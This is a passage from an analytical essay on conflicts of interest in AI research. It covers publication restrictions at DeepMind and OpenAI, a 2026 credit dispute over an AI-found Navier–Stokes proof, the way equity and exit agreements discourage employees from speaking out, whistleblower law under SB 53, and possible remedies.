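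The best open models follow closed ones by roughly four to eight months, so by the end of a six-month embargo, rivals may already have worked out most of what a paper contains. The paper still goes on the researcher's record, but another laboratory may have published the idea first and taken the credit.

The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) quotes Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs a Norwegian start-up that makes AI for scientists. She found it hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something as important as AlphaFold so readily under its new restrictions. One DeepMind researcher thought the company would be unlikely to release the original "transformers" paper today. That 2017 paper by Google researchers introduced the architecture behind most language models, including those of Google's competitors.

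DeepMind replied that under the changes researchers learned early what they could publish, which prevented wasted effort, and that it still published hundreds of papers a year. But a laboratory could publish hundreds of minor papers and withhold the few that matter most.

DeepMind also held back research that showed Google's models performing worse than others or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Trade secrecy is a poor justification for this. A rival can copy a better training method, but it gains much less from learning that a Google model did badly on a test. Customers and regulators have good reason to want that information.

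### Economic research at OpenAI

OpenAI's main dispute over publication also concerned unwelcome findings. Tom Cunningham, an economist there, left in September 2025. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). At least one other member of his team left. Anonymous sources said OpenAI had become reluctant to publish work on harms such as job losses, and that it preferred positive results.

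Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's policy research, had made a similar complaint when he left in October 2024, saying it had become hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding his team, which studied how ready the world was for AGI, and moving its members to other teams.

OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should still discuss hard subjects. But he argued that because OpenAI also puts AI into the world, people expect it to take responsibility for the outcomes.

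Kwon's argument is a good reason for OpenAI to propose remedies alongside bad news, but not to withhold the news. OpenAI's role in causing job losses also gives it a motive to play them down. However, the evidence of suppression is limited mainly to resignations and anonymous accounts, and eWeek does not identify a specific finding that OpenAI blocked. Outside economists would struggle to notice if OpenAI withheld findings, because it has much better data than they do on how people use ChatGPT.

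### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", that is, reach infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had been working on closely related problems in what they describe as a personal collaboration. They built on a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed in Spain. By 15 August they had proved blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations, which leave out a fluid's internal friction. They announced this 12 hours before OpenAI announced its own result, according to Quanta Magazine.

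Buckmaster suspected that OpenAI had heard about the pair's progress and adopted their approach. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that he knew of almost nobody else using a smooth force, so he saw a "bright red flag" when OpenAI told him its proof used one. The pair had also put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions and says he got no answer. He stressed that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data, and he called for an independent investigation.

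**OpenAI's account.** OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the company heard rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and decided to try its new model on all the open ones. About 100 agents first solved a version of the Euler problem with no outside force, so the company decided to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. About 10,000 agents then found the proof, 88 hours after the effort began. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that the proofs differ significantly. But it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

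OpenAI acknowledges that rumours about the pair prompted its effort, though it says it only later realised whom they concerned. The evidence that it took their method is much weaker. OpenAI gave its agents all four versions of the official problem, two of which allow an outside force, so the agents did not need a tip to try one. They could also read a stored copy of the internet that included the earlier work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The European Mathematical Society (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's proof cites that work and follows a closely related strategy. Published papers could therefore explain the resemblance without any private drafts.

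The pair's work could still have reached OpenAI's model through their Codex sessions. The Next Web's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* lists what would help settle the matter: which products and plans the pair used, whether their data was eligible for training, and the agents' logs. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model had no live access to the web. Neither point rules out that the sessions influenced the model through training, and only OpenAI has the training records.

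### The argument over authorship

Buckmaster and OpenAI also disagree about a call on 6 September. Buckmaster says that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author. Buckmaster also says that when he threatened to go public, Bubeck asked, "Why would you ruin your career?"

Bubeck says he never tried to remove Alpöge from the pair's own paper. By his account, they were discussing whether Buckmaster could be lead author of a rewritten version of OpenAI's proof, and he said this would be simpler if Alpöge did not work for Anthropic. He apologised for the remark about Buckmaster's career. He also shared his first message to Alpöge, which offered the pair "all the academic accolades" for the result.

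The accounts agree that OpenAI offered Buckmaster a role in writing up its proof but was unwilling to offer Alpöge one, because it understandably did not want to give a competitor's employee access to its internal technology. This meant, however, that Alpöge's employer affected what credit he could receive for work he did in a private collaboration.

Credit is also hard to divide between OpenAI's staff and its agents. Bubeck told Alpöge that the proof had needed "very little human input", which Buckmaster says turned out to be untrue. OpenAI's write-up describes staff moving agents between problems, giving them the Euler solution and using Codex to pass the best ideas between groups. Bubeck says the team didn't know enough fluid dynamics to contribute to the mathematics. The write-up and Bubeck's statement can both be accurate, because the staff could have managed the search without supplying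 the ideas.

Mathematicians worried most about the effect on open discussion. Terence Tao of UCLA wrote that even a rumour could now set off a huge AI effort to "flatten" a problem before the original project had reached its full potential, and that researchers might stop sharing promising directions. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter on 11 September criticising AI laboratories for putting speed ahead of checking, attribution and passing on understanding (Voss, 2026, *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof*).

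The pair still get credit for their own result, because OpenAI recognised that they were the first to prove blowup for the Euler equations with an outside force.

### Confiding an idea to a company's model

Researchers who put unpublished ideas into a company's model have little legal protection. Copyright does not cover ideas, and a court might not treat an idea as a trade secret if the researcher had accepted terms that allowed training. Their best protection is usually their contract with the company. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default, while people with personal accounts have to opt out. Live Science could not establish which kind of account Buckmaster had.

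Even a good contract is hard to enforce when the company holds all the records. A researcher who suspects a leak cannot trace it from a model's answers alone, because the answers don't show which of the millions of conversations in its training data contributed to them. Companies could make their promises more credible by letting an independent auditor examine their training data and their agents' logs during a dispute.

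However, no contract between a company and its user would stop a rumour, and a rumour was enough to start OpenAI's effort. News that somebody has solved a famous problem is valuable by itself, because it suggests that the problem is worth attacking now. Such news used to give competitors only a modest advantage, since they still needed months to find a solution. OpenAI needed less than four days, and its executives estimated that the effort cost millions of dollars.

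A cautious researcher could run an open-weight model on a private computer, so that no AI company sees the drafts. But the strongest open models are months behind the best closed models and need expensive hardware. Publishing early would establish who had the idea first, but it would also show a company with thousands of agents where to look. Buckmaster and Alpöge had wanted to spend weeks making their proofs readable, but they released them in a hurry, and Buckmaster apologised for the quality of the writing.

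## Pay, shares and the freedom to speak

An employer can discourage criticism without forbidding it. Researchers who own shares have a reason not to say anything that could lower the price, and under a strict contract, speaking out can put those shares or their next job at risk. A researcher who holds several positions may also have to judge a project that benefits their own company.

### Goertzel's three roles

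The small AGI projects of the 2000s had little money, but they already had conflicts of interest. In 2008 Goertzel led the company Novamente, co-founded OpenCog and took the title of director of research at the Singularity Institute. Novamente and the institute jointly funded OpenCog. Goertzel writes that OpenCog was the only research he directed at the institute. He gave up the title after the institute decided that OpenCog was outside its focus, but stayed on as an adviser.

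Goertzel, the charity's research director, had an obvious financial conflict of interest because the charity was paying to develop code that had come from his company, and the company could go on using it. Someone in that position should normally leave the funding decision to others. No public evidence shows that he abused his position.

The roles could also conflict over how dangerous AGI would be. By 2010 many people around the institute thought that an AGI without a proof of safety would probably wipe out humanity, and some told Goertzel that they hoped OpenCog would fail. He had spent years on the project, which gave him a reason to find their argument weak. But the institute's researchers had built their reputations on that argument, and Goertzel had serious objections to it. For example, he expected early systems to improve gradually, which would give people time to study them.

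OpenCog's volunteers could claim very little. Contributors to an open project generally keep the copyright in their code unless they sign it away. OpenCog's licence let anyone use and change the whole program, but it didn't entitle contributors to wages, a share of Novamente's profits or a vote on the project's direction. Novamente could sell its original code on other terms as long as it still owned the copyright, but it would have needed the volunteers' permission to do the same with their additions. Contributors who wanted more would have needed a written agreement.

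### How shares vest and when staff can sell them

For most researchers at AI companies, the main conflict comes from their pay. Shares usually vest over several years, so employees earn them in instalments and lose the rest if they leave. Best of AI, summarising a Business Insider article about OpenAI in 2023, puts base salaries at $300,000 or more, with $2 million of equity over four years.

Suppose a researcher has worked on those terms for two years and the share price has tripled. The researcher has $3 million in vested shares and expects to earn another $3 million over the next two years. A private company's shares have no public market, so staff who want to sell usually wait for a tender offer, in which investors buy employees' shares at a set price. The table shows what could happen if a tender offer is due in a few weeks.

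| What happens | Cash now | Shares held or still to vest |
|---|---|---|
| The sale goes ahead and the researcher stays | $3 million | $3 million |
| The researcher resigns but can still sell | $3 million | None |
| The sale collapses and the price falls by 80% | None | $1.2 million |

If the researcher sees a one-in-five chance of being fired for public criticism, speaking out has an expected cost of $600,000 in unvested shares, or two years' salary, which can deter criticism even if the company never threatens anyone.

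A completed share sale can make people freer, because someone with cash can afford to resign. Particle.news's *OpenAI Employees Sell $6.6 Billion in Shares in Pre-IPO Tender* says that more than 600 current and former staff took part in a sale in October 2025, an average of about $11 million each. OpenAI had raised the limit per person from $10 million to $30 million, and about 75 people reached the new limit.

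The pressure to stay quiet is therefore probably strongest just before a sale. Many Anthropic employees are at that point now, since they cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

### The letter of November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman while a share sale was pending. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the sale was in its final stages and could have closed the next month. More than 730 employees then signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman back, according to *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*.

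There is good evidence that money mattered. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, wrote that buyers in the stock sale had not yet sent the money and that the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman. She also understood that a venture capital firm had helped to draft the letter. The South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that some investors were considering writing down their OpenAI holdings to zero, apparently to put pressure on the board. Nover's *OpenAI moves forward with stock sale* reported that the sale was back on track after Altman returned.

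Few OpenAI employees wanted to work for Microsoft. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) says they disliked its bureaucracy and worried about losing money. Microsoft had verbally agreed to match their pay, but some doubted that it would. Many also felt pressure from colleagues to sign the open letter.

The staff may instead have believed in OpenAI and thought the board was about to destroy it. The directors had given almost no reasons for dismissing Altman, so even an employee with no shares could have found the decision reckless. Mira Murati, chief technology officer at the time of the dismissal, testified in 2026 that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. She criticised Altman's management but had wanted him to stay.

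Staff also heard much more from Altman's side. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who dismissed him, testified that the board heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

Ilya Sutskever's behaviour is hard to explain by money alone. He voted to dismiss Altman, then signed the letter, which he testified was an attempt to save the company from destruction, Fortune (2026) reported. At the time of the trial, he valued his stake at about $7 billion (Bloomberg Law, *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion*, 2026). It was worth much less in 2023, but still enough that someone who cared only about money would probably not have started the crisis.

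The two explanations are hard to separate for most of the staff, because Altman's return would save both the company and the value of its shares. Comparing how readily people with few shares and people with many signed would help, but nobody has published that comparison. Money probably led more people to sign, but the evidence does not show that most signatories would have accepted the board's decision if they had owned no shares.

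### Meta's offers in 2025

Large job offers from a competitor are a better test, because an employee can choose between the money and the company they believe in. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though a Meta executive said he was exaggerating how common such offers were. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million over four years and then accepted about $250 million. Several OpenAI researchers moved to Meta, including Shengjia Zhao, who became chief scientist of its new AI lab.

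Dario Amodei said that many Anthropic employees had turned Meta down, some without agreeing to talk to Zuckerberg, and that Anthropic would not abandon its pay scale to match individual offers. These refusals suggest that belief in a company can matter more to employees than a great deal of money.

However, some of the people who refused may have ended up richer than if they had left. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and about $1.5 trillion at its public offering 20 months later. An employee who believes a company will succeed usually also believes its shares will rise, so even these refusals do not fully distinguish loyalty from self-interest.

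### What the founders own

Brockman testified in May 2026 that his stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested none of his own money, Newsday (2026) reported. Musk's lawyer questioned him about a journal entry from 2017, when the founders were discussing a for-profit company. Brockman had written "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

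The entry shows that Brockman was thinking about his own wealth while he helped to decide the future of a charity. That is a conflict of interest, but it doesn't prove he would have decided differently without it. OpenAI needed far more money than donors were giving, so someone with no hope of becoming rich could also have favoured a for-profit company. The court never had to settle the matter, because Musk had sued too late.

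Brockman is the most visible case, but OpenAI's employees together own about 25% of the company, almost as much as the Foundation, according to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*. At the $852 billion valuation reported by Newsday, their shares are worth more than $200 billion. Joshua Achiam, who testified for OpenAI, acknowledged a stake worth more than $10 million, The American Bazaar (2026) reported.

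A witness's financial stake is a reason to check their testimony, but not to ignore it. Sutskever, with about $7 billion at risk, confirmed that he had once accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Critics can have financial interests too. Musk owned a competitor, and his expert witness on charities, David Schizer, had earned at least $300,000 from the case by the time he testified.

### The pledges of Anthropic's founders

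Anthropic's seven co-founders have each promised to give away 80% of their shares. Their interest in philanthropy seems to predate their wealth. According to Pollard, Jared Kaplan recalls that he and Dario Amodei, as doctoral students, discussed which charities do the most good. Amodei worried about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" in a January 2026 essay, quoted in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026).

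The pledge was worth $112 billion at the offering price. But *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) points out that the company's filing describes it as a "voluntary, revocable" statement of intent. The founders have not decided when or to whom they will give, and they may have to wait up to a year before selling most of their shares.

At the same price, each founder's shares were worth roughly $20 billion. A founder who kept the promise would still have about $4 billion. If a safety decision then cut the share price by 10%, that founder would lose $400 million instead of $2 billion.

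Someone with $4 billion may not care much about losing a tenth of it. Shares may influence the researcher in the earlier example more, because $3 million could mean a house or an early retirement. That researcher may also have more direct access to evidence that a model is dangerous.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Unvested shares give employees a reason to stay. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that departing OpenAI staff could also lose vested shares, which they had already earned, if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed.

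In two cases that Vox reviewed, leaked documents showed that OpenAI pressured departing employees by sending them long, complicated exit papers that expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on OpenAI's governance team, refused to sign. He expected this to cost him about $1.7 million in shares, which he said was around 85% of his family's wealth. That makes his refusal much stronger evidence of conviction than a signature on the 2023 letter.

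Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the provision allowing it to. Vox then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI this power. OpenAI removed the provision, told former employees they could keep their shares, and released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless it had made the same promise to them.

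OpenAI may well have been telling the truth when it said it had never cancelled any shares. But the threat of losing them could still have kept former employees from speaking, and nobody can count the warnings they decided not to give.

OpenAI also had a less drastic way to put pressure on former staff, which was to limit how many shares they could sell. CNBC reported in June 2024 that former staff could sell only $2 million of shares in recent rounds, while current staff could sell $10 million. OpenAI then promised both groups the same limit.

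### A right to warn

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, six of them anonymously. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks from AI were not yet regulated.

"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" called on companies to stop using contracts or threats to employees' shares to prevent criticism about risk. It also called on them to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. If those channels failed, the letter said, staff should be able to go public without retaliation, while protecting trade secrets as far as possible.

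In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the court hearing Musk's lawsuit to accept a brief in which they accused the company of betraying its mission. Fortune reported that the law professor Lawrence Lessig filed the request for them. Rosie Campbell, who left OpenAI after it dissolved her safety team, testified at the trial that the mission would be difficult to achieve without that kind of work.

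These people spoke after they had left, when they no longer had a job or unvested shares to lose. Their knowledge of the company goes out of date quickly, so the most useful warnings would come from current staff, who have the most to lose by speaking out.

### What the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, came into force in January 2026. It bars developers of the most powerful models from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger, or from using a contract to stop them. To be protected, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act. The danger does not have to involve anything illegal, so the law addresses the main complaint in the open letter.

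The largest developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally and send whoever makes a report monthly updates on the investigation. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway.

SB 53 still leaves large gaps:

- **Who it covers:** only employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who stumbles on a danger while doing something else may not qualify, and nor do contractors.
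- **Which dangers count:** a catastrophic risk has to threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a listed kind. Tom Cunningham's complaint about OpenAI's economic research would not count.
- **Whom they can tell:** the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act. The Act does not protect someone who goes to a newspaper.

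Other laws fill some of these gaps. California already protected employees in any job who report suspected lawbreaking to the government. American securities rules forbid companies from obstructing reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and in July 2024 whistleblowers told the Commission that OpenAI's agreements obstructed such reports. Now that Anthropic is a listed company, its employees also have federal protection if they report that it has misled shareholders. This protection could cover reports of false statements about safety, but not reports of a danger the company has described honestly.

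### Terms that delay the next job

A non-compete clause bars someone from working for a rival for a set period after leaving a job. California enforces almost none of them, which helps explain how OpenAI staff could leave to found Anthropic. This policy also gives employers there more reason to use unvested shares to keep people.

British courts can enforce a non-compete clause if it is reasonable. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used non-competes of up to a year for some staff in London, and often kept paying them during that period. Google said its contracts were in line with market standards.

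A paid year off makes it harder to resign in protest, though it does not stop anyone from criticising DeepMind. A researcher who waits a year may also return with outdated knowledge. Short, paid restrictions are easier to defend, because a company has a legitimate interest in keeping its latest methods from a competitor.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

The founders' pledges suggest giving the shares away as one remedy. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a donation programme, and Canelakes reports that the company matches longer-serving employees' pledged shares three to one. A completed gift removes the donor's personal interest in those shares. But if the charity keeps them, the donor may still want the price to rise, for the same reason as the OpenAI Foundation's directors, so selling the shares and donating the proceeds would better resolve the conflict. There is no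 good evidence yet on whether researchers who have pledged their shares judge risks differently from those who haven't.

Companies can also give some decisions to people who own no shares. It is encouraging that most of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had no financial stake, but employees who did have one forced them to back down. Anthropic's trustees have no stake either, yet they left a board seat empty for months. Ambition and loyalty can also bias people who own no shares. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, yet he turned it into a more commercial company.

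Disclosure is easier, and the 2026 trial revealed much about the founders' stakes that the public had not known. But experiments suggest that disclosure can make advice more biased. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. On average they suggested about $20 when their conflict was secret and about $24 when they had to disclose it, perhaps because they felt the warning entitled them to exaggerate. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough to offset the increase. Disclosure should work better when a board or regulator can respond by seeking advice from someone else.

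Medicine offers the best evidence for independent funding. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review, found that studies of drugs and medical devices were about 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions when the manufacturer sponsored them. Part of the gap could arise because companies test their most promising products, and nobody has measured a comparable figure for AI safety research. Independent AI researchers would also need access as well as outside funding. Many safety questions can't be answered without a company's weights, data or unreleased models, and a company that dislikes a researcher's findings can refuse access next time.
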